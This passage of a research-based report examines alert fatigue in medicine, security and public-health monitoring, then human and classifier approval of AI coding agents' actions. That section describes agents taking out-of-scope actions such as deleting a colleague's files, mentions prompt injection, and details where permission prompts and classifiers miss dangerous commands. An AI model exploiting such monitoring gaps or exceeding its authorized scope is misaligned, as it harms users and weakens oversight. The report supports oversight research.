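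For each additional reminder that clinicians received per visit, they were about 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. If extra reminders caused this drop, they would soon become self-defeating. Suppose that a clinician who gets one reminder per visit accepts it with probability p. With n reminders, the expected number accepted is

n × p × 0.7^(n − 1)

| Reminders per visit | Reminders accepted, relative to a visit with one |
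|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 1.01 |

On these figures, a clinician who receives six reminders accepts no more in total than one who receives a single reminder. This calculation is only illustrative, because it assumes that acceptance falls by the same proportion with each additional reminder, and because Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians rather than varying the number of reminders. Clinicians who received more reminders may have had patients whose problems left less time for preventive care, although the analysis adjusted for how many conditions the patients had.

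An increase of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders was also associated with a 10% drop in acceptance. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 52% when they had accepted it the first time. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. Many of these overrides may have been deliberate, since a doctor who has already decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together has little reason to reconsider at every renewal.

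The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference to acceptance. Ancker and colleagues treat this as evidence that general workload has no effect, but annual totals do not show how rushed a particular visit was. A part-time doctor who sees few patients a year can have as little time for each one as a full-time colleague.

The researchers tested for desensitisation by checking whether acceptance of six new reminders fell as clinicians got used to them. Only one, a reminder about flu vaccination, showed an early peak followed by a decline. The decline probably came from patients who had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

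This is fairly weak evidence against habituation. The clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may already have been habituated to the format when the new ones appeared. In Vance, Eargle and colleagues' experiment, people paid less attention to a new security warning if it resembled a frequent notification. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

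### What questionnaires about alarm fatigue measure

Many studies of alarm fatigue do not observe how people respond to alarms. Michels and colleagues counted 16 uses of questionnaires in the 32 publications they reviewed, but only six of observation or direct measurement. Two publications reported laboratory experiments, and none used physiological measurements. Some of the direct measurements were counts of alarms, which measure people's exposure to alarms but not their reactions.

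The results often conflict. Some studies found more alarm fatigue on night shifts, while others found more on day shifts. Long hours and high mental workload were associated with alarm fatigue in some studies, but another found no link with average weekly workload. Michels and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies, so their review cannot show which findings are more reliable. Their proposed definition of alarm fatigue includes both strain and reduced responsiveness. A questionnaire about feelings cannot establish both, because a nurse may find alarms exhausting and still answer them promptly.

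In *Nurses' Clinical Alarm–Related Behaviors and Their Associated Factors in Malawian Critical Care*, Kamuyalo, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 434 nurses to rate how often they responded to, ignored and muted alarms, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The average ratings were 4.34 for responding to all alarms in their area and 4.46 for responding immediately, but near the middle of the scale for ignoring alarms they thought were false and for muting alarms that were often false. These answers are hard to reconcile, and some nurses probably reported what they thought they should do.

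More experienced nurses reported slightly worse behaviour. They may have become habituated, learned which alarms they could safely ignore, or been more candid. In Michels and colleagues' review, experience was associated with more alarm fatigue in one study and less in others. Zhu and colleagues' interviews suggest how both could happen. New nurses sometimes failed to notice an alarm beside them, or interrupted their work for a trivial one. With practice they learned to tell from the sound which device was alarming and how urgent it was, but some later became less alert to the sounds.

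### Whether alarm fatigue harms patients

A high volume of alarms harms patients only if it makes staff miss important alarms or respond too late, and a prompt response could have prevented the harm. Evidence for one of these conditions does not establish the other.

Incident reports show that alarms can go unanswered before a death. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 at a prestigious American hospital after several low-heart-rate alarms. Nobody on the unit remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recorded 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. According to Zhu and colleagues, 80 were fatal and 13 caused a permanent loss of function.

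These figures do not show how often alarm fatigue kills patients. Zhu and colleagues note that the true number of events may be up to ten times higher than the number reported, and the high share of deaths suggests that hospitals seldom report less serious cases. But "alarm-related" covers more than alarm fatigue, although Bonafide and colleagues say the Commission named fatigue as the most common contributing factor. Investigators also start from a death and look for causes, so they do not examine the many shifts with just as many alarms on which nurses responded in time.

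Studies of prescribing provide some evidence that ignoring alerts can lead to harm. Poly and colleagues list five studies in which adverse drug events increased after inappropriate overrides. But those results do not show that too many alerts caused doctors to make the inappropriate overrides.

Controlled evidence for the whole sequence is much harder to obtain. In 2015, Bonafide and colleagues noted a lack of earlier evidence linking nonactionable alarms to slower responses or harm to patients. Their study measured response times but not patient outcomes.

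By a rough calculation, a trial testing whether fewer alarms prevent cardiac or respiratory arrests would have to be very large. In Drew and colleagues' study, 3.7% of patients had such an arrest. Suppose that reducing the number of alarms would prevent one in ten of these. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 39,000 patients with fewer alarms and another 39,000 for comparison. The five intensive care units in San Francisco would take about seven years to treat 39,000 patients. The trial would need even more patients if it assigned whole units, rather than individual patients, to have fewer alarms.

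Alerts may make a hospital safer even if staff ignore most of them, since a doctor who overrides nine in ten may still catch a dangerous prescription because of the other one. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) cites earlier reviews which found that electronic prescribing with decision support reduced errors.

### What security analysts mean by a false positive

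Security teams also receive many alerts that are accurate but require no action. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners from security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's networks, and interviewed 21. Practitioners said their tools produced many false positives, which they had to check by hand. But most of these were what the researchers call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detected the activity it was looking for, but the activity was legitimate in that organisation.

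A tool that detects bulk copying of files may give an alert every night when the backup runs. Either the tool needs the backup schedule or an analyst has to learn to recognise the backup, because better detection of bulk copying would not help. An analyst who recognises the backup may close the alert in seconds, but could then miss an intruder who copies files at the same time of night.

The distinction between benign triggers and mistakes by the tool makes it risky to compare published false positive rates. If 95 of 100 alerts are benign triggers, 4 are mistakes by the tool and 1 is an attack, analysts might say that 99% are false positives, while the tool's maker might say that the tool was right 96% of the time. Either way, analysts have the same 100 alerts to investigate, only one of which reveals an attack.

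Interviews with so few people cannot show how often analysts neglect true alerts. They therefore do not test Axelsson's prediction that security officers would learn to ignore every alarm if the PPV were low.

### Public health reviewers who abandoned alerts

*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that gave up on alerts completely. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University checks up to five million data points a day, including counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, for signs of an outbreak or an error in the data. The team tried flagging statistically unusual values, but this produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. Grouping the alerts reduced the number but hid important events, because nobody knew in advance which grouping would be useful.

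Reviewers went back to inspecting the data by hand, guided by intuition and the news. They did this for 120 weeks and typically found one or two events per session. They missed other events, particularly in small regions and in data the screen did not show first.

Reviewers received too many alerts. They also did not know where to start, because a fixed threshold treated slightly unusual values and extreme ones alike. When the alerts they opened were unimportant, they could not tell whether it was a quiet day or the threshold was wrong, so they had no good way of deciding whether to keep looking.

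The group replaced the alerts with a ranked list. An AI method scores each data point by how much it differs from what reviewers would expect, and the list starts with the most surprising data. Reviewers work down the list until they run out of time or the remaining items no longer seem worth checking. The final version also has filters, maps, and charts that compare a region with its neighbours.

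Ranking changes which alerts people leave unchecked, though checking them all would still take as long. The analyst with time for 48 of 500 alerts would find, on average, fewer than one of the nine true ones by choosing at random. If a ranking put six of the nine among the top 48, the analyst would find those six in the same eight hours.

In a three-month evaluation, reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as by manual inspection and about five times as fast as with an earlier, basic version of the ranked list. They recorded up to 49 events in a session. Reviewers using the basic list were therefore already about ten times as fast as by manual inspection, so ranking itself probably accounted for much of the gain.

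The 54-fold gain was measured against the manual inspection that reviewers adopted after the alerts had failed, although the paper's summary describes it as an improvement on alert-based methods. Only three people reviewed the data, and the group that designed the system also evaluated it. The new interface made events easier to record, which would have raised the count even if reviewers had noticed no more of them. The evaluation also had no independent list of real events, so it could not show how many events reviewers missed. A ranked list can still place a small region's outbreak too low for anyone to reach, and some people who depend on Delphi's data had worried that an AI method would overlook their regions.

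## Human approval of AI agents' actions

Delphi's reviewers could stop reading their list when they ran out of time. People who supervise an AI agent have less freedom to stop, because an agent that needs permission stops working until they answer. According to Anthropic, programmers who use its coding agent may have to approve or deny dozens or hundreds of actions a day, often while they are busy with something else.

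### How a permission prompt works

A coding agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a command, change a file or send something over the internet. Some calls run immediately. For others, the software pauses the agent and gives the user a permission prompt, which usually shows the exact command. The user can allow it, refuse it or, in many products, allow all similar commands from then on. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some products that also let the user edit the action or attach comments before approving it.

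A permission prompt appears because an action belongs to a class that could do damage, such as shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), whether or not the particular command looks dangerous. A smoke alarm, by contrast, responds to a reading. Within that class, the prompt has a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100%, so its PPV equals the base rate. If 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, only one prompt in 1,000 flags a dangerous action. Even the poor detector in this report's first worked example had a PPV about 18 times as high.

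A nurse who ignores a monitor's alarm leaves the patient unattended, whereas a programmer who ignores a prompt leaves the agent idle. This is safe, but no work gets done, so people clear prompts by approving them, which is equivalent to overriding an alert.

Reading an approval prompt may not help users much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Incident reports leave out cases where a user caught the problem, so these counts do not show how often review fails.

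### What a 97% approval rate means

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% in its earlier article. When the agent instead presented a plan for the whole task, users rejected it 39% of the time. The company concluded that many users were approving commands by reflex.

The approval rate alone cannot establish this. Nearly all the commands were probably harmless and deserved approval, so two very different users could both approve 97% of them.

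| Per 10,000 prompts, 10 of them dangerous | Attentive user | User who rejects 3% at random |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions rejected | 10 | 0.3 on average |
| Harmless actions rejected | 290 | about 300 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

The attentive user might reject 290 harmless actions because the agent had picked the wrong file or a clumsy method. Plans give people much more to disagree with than actions do, and changing a plan before work starts takes little effort, so even users who read every prompt would probably reject plans more often. The 39% does show that the same people are willing to say no.

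Users' settings are better evidence that they don't think the prompts are worth answering. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and these rules were often broad enough to allow almost anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

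### One dangerous command among the prompts

To find out whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they blocked.

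| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the classifier could stop a command, 943 commands, or 89.6%, would have been stopped. Adding the tester to the classifier raised the share stopped by about half a percentage point. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed. They caught fewer, so those commands were apparently harder for people too.

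If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous in ordinary use, people as attentive as these testers would have to answer about 175,500 prompts to stop one command that the classifier would have let through. At five seconds a prompt, that would take about 240 hours.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation, learned distrust and tiredness could each explain the decline. It could also have arisen because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. But fatigue cannot explain most of the failures, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start.

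The setting probably made the testers less careful than they would be at work. They were in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, and could reasonably assume that nothing they approved would do lasting damage. Some participants in early browser-warning experiments felt safe in the laboratory for the same reason. Each tester also encountered only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether people would improve after discovering a mistake, as students did in the spacecraft experiments.

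The 89% figure is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. The 0.4% rate in Anthropic's earlier test suggests that the classifier was not blocking indiscriminately. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted on his weblog that constant requests for confirmation wear people out, but pointed to the 11% of commands the classifier missed. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to the agent in a web page or file.

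People did much better in a smaller experiment reported in Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones.

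Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, supervising was the participants' only job, and 39% of the prompts concerned overreach. The studies also differed in what participants were meant to block. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few would call dangerous, but only 7 of 34 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. The two blocking rates are not directly comparable, but 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention.

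### Letting a classifier decide

Anthropic responded by no longer asking users to approve most actions. On 14 August 2026, auto mode, in which the classifier reviews actions in the user's place, became the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later version made auto mode the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan.

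Anthropic describes three levels of review. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. Edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later, also run immediately. A classifier judges the rest, including shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. This prevents the agent from arguing for an action and keeps instructions planted in a web page away from the classifier.

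When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a wrong block usually leads to one retry rather than an interruption. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and some switch back to manual approval when they work on live systems, where mistakes do the most damage. This alone could make manual approval look worse. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure the risk in an ordinary one.

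In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in the automated checkers of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They used 128 tasks, such as deleting old files from an experiment, from the benchmark in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). Some requests did not say whose files the agent could delete, and agents sometimes chose a colleague's. The three checkers approved between 54% and 93% of unauthorized actions while the agents worked.

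Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same actions, first with the original request and then with a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to touch.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Out-of-scope actions approved, limits stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| Permitted actions blocked, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
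| Permitted actions blocked, limits stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

The extra sentence reduced both kinds of error, which a change of threshold would not do. More capable models did not reliably help. A stronger model in Claude Code's checker cut misses from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because it refused to answer the harder requests and the product treats a refusal as a block. The stronger model also raised false blocks in another set of tasks from 23 to 134 out of 224.

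These results are compatible with the 89% in Anthropic's experiment. A clearly dangerous command is recognizable on its own, but a command that deletes a colleague's files looks just like one that deletes the user's own. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything it had read. A person who knows who owns the files has information that the checker lacks.

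### What is left for the person to do

Much of the supervision now happens before the agent starts. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the limits written down, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 attempts. But the researchers took those limits from the benchmark's answers, while a real user has to think of them in advance.

People may also prefer not to commit to rules in advance. Yan asked 35 participants to set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions that overreached, they approved two-thirds of them, and overall they blocked less overreach than people who had decided on each action individually. Yan added some of this group after random assignment ended, so the comparison is less reliable.

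The user must handle anything the classifier sends back while the agent runs. These requests deserve more thought than ordinary prompts, but they may arrive after the user has spent hours on something else. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. He left one agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three sets of proposed code changes in the morning.

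Noticing the dangerous actions that the classifier misses is the hardest task, because no alert marks them. The classifier makes the work safer, but it also makes the remaining dangerous actions rarer and so harder to find. Suppose again that 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, and that the classifier misses 17% of them and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the others. It would allow about 9,950 actions, of which 1.7 on average would be dangerous. A person looking for these would be searching for about one action in 5,900, whereas one manual prompt in 1,000 concerned a dangerous action.

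The number of blocks is weak evidence of how well the classifier is working. Gusto, a business software company, found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions and took this as evidence that the classifier was useful. With a false-block rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce that figure if a typical session contained about 26 actions. Somebody would have to examine the blocked actions to find out how many were dangerous.

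Most users instead have to review the finished work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who also set rules beforehand, planned with the agent and watched it work. Because agent-written code was hard to review, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some than on others. As with the students who opened the right readings and still accepted a wrong diagnosis, how much people checked was a poor measure of how well they supervised.

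Code review also misses actions that don't appear in the code, such as sending a file to the wrong place. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents had done. Even a thorough audit happens too late to stop a password from leaking. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems, and an engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he does so.

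### Whether agents wear out their supervisors

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that companies design agents in ways that damage the abilities people need to supervise them. Agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can follow, and users who are also trying to finish a job respond by approving quickly. As the agent takes over more of the work, users practise less, lose track of what is happening and become less able to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in industrial plants in 1983, observing that better automation leaves operators less prepared for the rare occasion when it fails.

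They add that training could make the problem worse. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next version of the agent will then produce more of them, and users will check its work even less.

Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. The fall from 17% to 5% fits the claim that repeated approval weakens scrutiny. The evidence for lost skill comes largely from other uses of automation and AI, including a study of brain activity during essay writing, and Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop only as a possibility. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. Air traffic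 controllers adapted to frequent false alerts, but they were watching the same aircraft as the software, while someone with four agents running in the background has no such independent view.

Those who favour automated review reply that routine prompts waste limited attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. The second system's routine requests use up the attention that the person needs for the dangerous one, so referring more actions is not necessarily safer. In the paper's model, safety is highest when the system refers only some of its actions. The paper did not test human reviewers, so this result depends on how the model represents fatigue.

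Yan's experiment was a small test of whether people judge an agent's actions better when they see fewer prompts. For 44 participants, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. This raised the share of prompts that involved overreach from 39% to 70%, yet these participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by participants who reviewed all 18 actions. However, 18 prompts in a few minutes are unlikely to exhaust anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a programmer would respond to the hundredth prompt of the day.

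Mitchell and colleagues also recommend reserving approval for decisions that need human judgment and letting machines check the rest, but the two sides disagree about whether that is enough. Anthropic's experiment compared people alone with the classifier alone, so it did not measure how well people handle the few decisions that auto mode returns to them. A better test would follow two groups for several months, one using manual approval and the other auto mode, and then give both the same difficult requests. If the auto mode group did better, that would suggest people were giving the attention they saved to the decisions that needed it. If it did worse, Mitchell and colleagues' concern about lost skill would be more convincing.

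Until such a test exists, the case for the classifier rests mainly on obvious dangers, where even a user who contributed nothing would be safer with it than the testers were without it. The case for involving people is strongest when the agent's limits depend on something only they know. People can often provide that information more reliably by writing it down at the start than by approving commands one at a time.

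### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risk, the context and how independently the system acts. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

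Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of what it calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This is a modest requirement, since most of the students in Bahner and colleagues' study accepted a wrong diagnosis despite a warning that the aid could fail. The broader duty to make effective oversight possible is more demanding, but the article sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer should catch.

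These rules do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) set their start date at 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software for screening job applicants, and at 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product-safety law, such as AI in medical devices. An ordinary coding agent is not high-risk just because it asks for permission, so most of the prompts described here will remain outside Article 14 after those dates.

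## Making alerts fewer and more useful

Delphi's reviewers made better use of their limited time once a ranked list showed them where to start. Other remedies change when a detector gives an alert, what the alert shows or who sees it first. Each addresses only some causes of weak responses. For instance, changing a warning's appearance slows habituation but doesn't reduce how many alerts people receive or how many are false.

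### What each threshold costs in misses

Raising a detector's threshold reduces overload because fewer alerts arrive, and it gives people less reason to distrust those alerts because a larger share of them are true. It also causes more misses, and each further increase adds more misses than the last. The table shows results at several thresholds for the detector from the first worked example, with 10 dangerous actions among 10,000. The last column assumes that a person has time to check 50 alerts and picks them at random.

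| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | False alarms | Misses by the detector | False alarms avoided per extra miss | Dangerous actions the person finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 500 | 1.0 | – | 0.9 |
| 2% | 81% | 200 | 1.9 | about 330 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 73% | 100 | 2.7 | about 120 | 3.4 |
| 0.5% | 64% | 50 | 3.6 | about 55 | 5.7 |
| 0.1% | 43% | 10 | 5.7 | about 20 | 4.3 |

If a miss does as much harm as 100 false alarms, a team that can check every alert should choose the 1% setting, because the next stricter setting avoids only about 55 false alarms for each extra miss. A person who can check only 50 alerts does better at 0.5%. At the most sensitive setting, the detector misses one dangerous action in ten, but a person who checks only 50 of its alerts misses nine in ten. The best threshold for a detector alone can therefore be a bad one for the detector and its user together, as Gadala,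 Strigini and Ayton (2021) argue in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*.

False alarms can also make people miss problems that the system did not flag. Gadala and colleagues cite a study of breast X-rays in which a higher rate of false prompts made readers miss more possible cancers in areas the software had not marked.

A stricter threshold works best when a detector's higher-scoring alerts are more often correct. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, built software that compared doctors' orders with those for similar past patients and flagged unusual ones. Experts reviewed 222 alerts. Between 25% and 66% were true, depending on the kind of order, and the share was highest for the most unusual orders. A hospital could show only those alerts, but it would miss any errors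 among the less unusual orders.

### Whether one threshold suits everyone

Gadala and colleagues give two plausible but contradictory arguments about how sensitive collision warnings should be for novice drivers. Novices overlook more hazards than experts, so they might need a more sensitive system. But they might also brake sharply at false alarms that experts would ignore, in which case they would need a less sensitive one. Which effect is larger depends on the drivers and the road, so designers have to measure it.

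The researchers tested the idea with a simulated spell-checker, which 47 people used to correct four passages of about 650 words. On an easy passage with 13 misspellings, the sensitive setting highlighted all 13, along with 9 correct words. The strict setting highlighted 7 misspellings and 3 correct words. Each setting therefore made nine mistakes, but all of the sensitive setting's were false alarms, while most of the strict setting's were misses. The two settings also made equal numbers of mistakes on the difficult passages.

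On average, the setting made little difference. People left 6.8 errors in an easy passage with the sensitive setting and 7.5 with the strict one, and about 12 in a difficult passage with either. But the effect differed between stronger and weaker editors. On easy passages, the stronger half left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while the weaker half did better with the strict one. On difficult passages, the weaker half did better with the sensitive setting, and the stronger half did about equally well with both.

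The evidence for this pattern is uneven. Gadala and colleagues ran eight tests of whether the best setting depended on ability alone, and only one was statistically significant, which could easily happen by chance. Three of their four tests of whether it depended on ability and difficulty together were significant, and the fourth was close. The 30% figure is less certain than the general point that an average can hide opposite effects.

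Letting people choose their own threshold would not solve the problem. Of the 35 participants who preferred one setting, no significant majority chose the one that had helped them more, and better spellers were no better at choosing. Gadala and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people moved a threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time. A hospital or company would do better to test settings on a sample of its own staff and cases.

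### Wider limits and short delays in hospitals

Many hospital alarms sound for readings that cross a limit briefly and then return to range on their own. A short delay prevents these alarms without changing the limit, because the monitor sounds only if the reading stays out of range. Engineers also use a dead-band, which requires a reading to move some distance back inside the limit before the alarm resets. Without one, a reading that hovers at the limit can set off the same alarm repeatedly. Both methods reduce overload and repetition and raise the share of alarms worth answering.

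McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, tried these changes on a ward for newborns at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Staff aimed to keep the babies' blood oxygen between 90% and 95%, and the monitor gave a lower-priority "yellow" alarm whenever it stayed outside that range for 10 seconds. Observers watched 131 yellow alarms that stopped by themselves and found that 128 had needed no action. The team then changed the settings in steps and counted this kind of alarm.

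| Oxygen limits | Delay before the alarm | Sensor | Alarms per patient per hour | Time in target range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–95% | 10 seconds | Old | 14 | 50% |
| 88–97% | 10 seconds | Old | 10 | 47% |
| 88–97% | 10 seconds | New | 8 | 54% |
| 88–97% | 20 seconds for low readings | Old | 6 | 49% |
| 88–97% | 20 seconds for low readings | New | 8 | 51% |
| 86–97% | 20 seconds | New | 5 | 50% |
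| 86–97% | 20 seconds | Old | 6 | – |

Wider limits reduced the rate from 14 alarms an hour to 10, and a longer alarm delay for low readings reduced it to 6. The new sensor's contribution is unclear, because alarms were less frequent with it in one comparison and more frequent in another. The rate was still only 6 an hour in later checks with the old sensor.

The babies spent as much time in the target range as before, which is reassuring, but their drops below it could still have become deeper or longer. The project also had no comparison ward and covered only 40 babies, too few to reveal a rare injury.

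Staff attitudes changed little. The share who agreed that frequent alarms reduced trust and led people to ignore alarms or turn them off was 84% before the changes and 91% after. The share who had seen a delayed response to an urgent situation was 37% before and 34% after. Staff may have based their answers on years of experience, or five alarms an hour for each baby may still have been too many. But fewer staff reported that parents had worried about slow responses (32%, down from 51%).

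*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar finding from another intensive care unit, where new settings and staff training together did not relieve alarm fatigue enough. Training can still change how nurses respond. In the study of the alarm manual, nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before a four-hour workshop and 46.9% afterwards.

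The best mix of limits and delays depends on the measurement. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimated from past records that lowering the oxygen limit from 90% to 88% would remove up to 30% of low-oxygen alarms, and a 10-second delay up to 42%. For low blood pressure, a lower limit would remove up to 68% of alarms but a delay would remove at most 11%, perhaps because a cuff takes separate readings minutes apart. These are upper bounds because some readings would have gone on to cross the new limit too. A 10-second delay also matters much less when oxygen is drifting down than when a heart has stopped.

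Fitting limits to each patient avoids some of this compromise. The review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* describes a study in which adjusting heart and breathing limits by 15% cut nonactionable alarms by 43% without compromising patients' safety. But Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018) point out in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* that busy nurses with alarm fatigue may not get round to adjusting the limits.

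An accurate alarm can also be useless if the operator has already seen the problem coming. Herdt and colleagues used an eye tracker to detect when 24 engineering students had looked at a gauge shortly before its alarm. In those cases, the software replaced the chime and bright highlight with a silent outline. The students preferred this to ordinary alarms, but it did not significantly improve their performance on a second task. Looking at a gauge also does not prove that someone has understood it. The students described earlier who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened the right readings.

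### A trial that took alarms away

A randomised trial in Melbourne recorded how often patients fell when ordinary wards used fewer alarms or none. Counting alarms before and after a change does not show how the change affected patients.

*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) studied pressure pads that set off an alarm when a patient at risk of falling leaves a bed or chair. Earlier research had found that 52% of these alarms were false and that nurses not already in the room took 65 seconds on average to arrive, by which time a patient may have fallen. The researchers chose at random whether each of 18 wards would reduce or stop its use of the alarms, and when it would do so.

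Hospital managers and clinicians agreed beforehand that the alarms would have to prevent at least 2 falls per 1,000 patient-days to justify their cost and disturbance. Wards averaged about 10 falls per 1,000 patient-days before the change.

| Compared with usual alarm use | Estimated change in falls per 1,000 patient-days | Largest plausible increase |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced use | +0.22 | 2.00 |
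| No alarms | +0.90 | 3.68 |

The trial ruled out an unacceptable increase when wards reduced their use of the alarms, but only narrowly. It could not rule one out when wards stopped using the alarms completely, though it did not show that one occurred. Patients on those wards reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less often.

The wards told to stop using the alarms did so in only 29 of 45 monthly records, because nurses could still use one if they thought a patient needed it. The trial is therefore a better test of the policy than of the alarms themselves. The limit of 2 falls was also a value judgment, and a hospital that would accept only one extra fall could not rely on this result.

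### Fewer and tiered alerts about prescriptions

Hospitals can turn off prescribing alerts by type, since the software already tracks which rule produced each one. Removing the least useful rules reduces overload and should also reduce distrust, because the remaining alerts are more often relevant.

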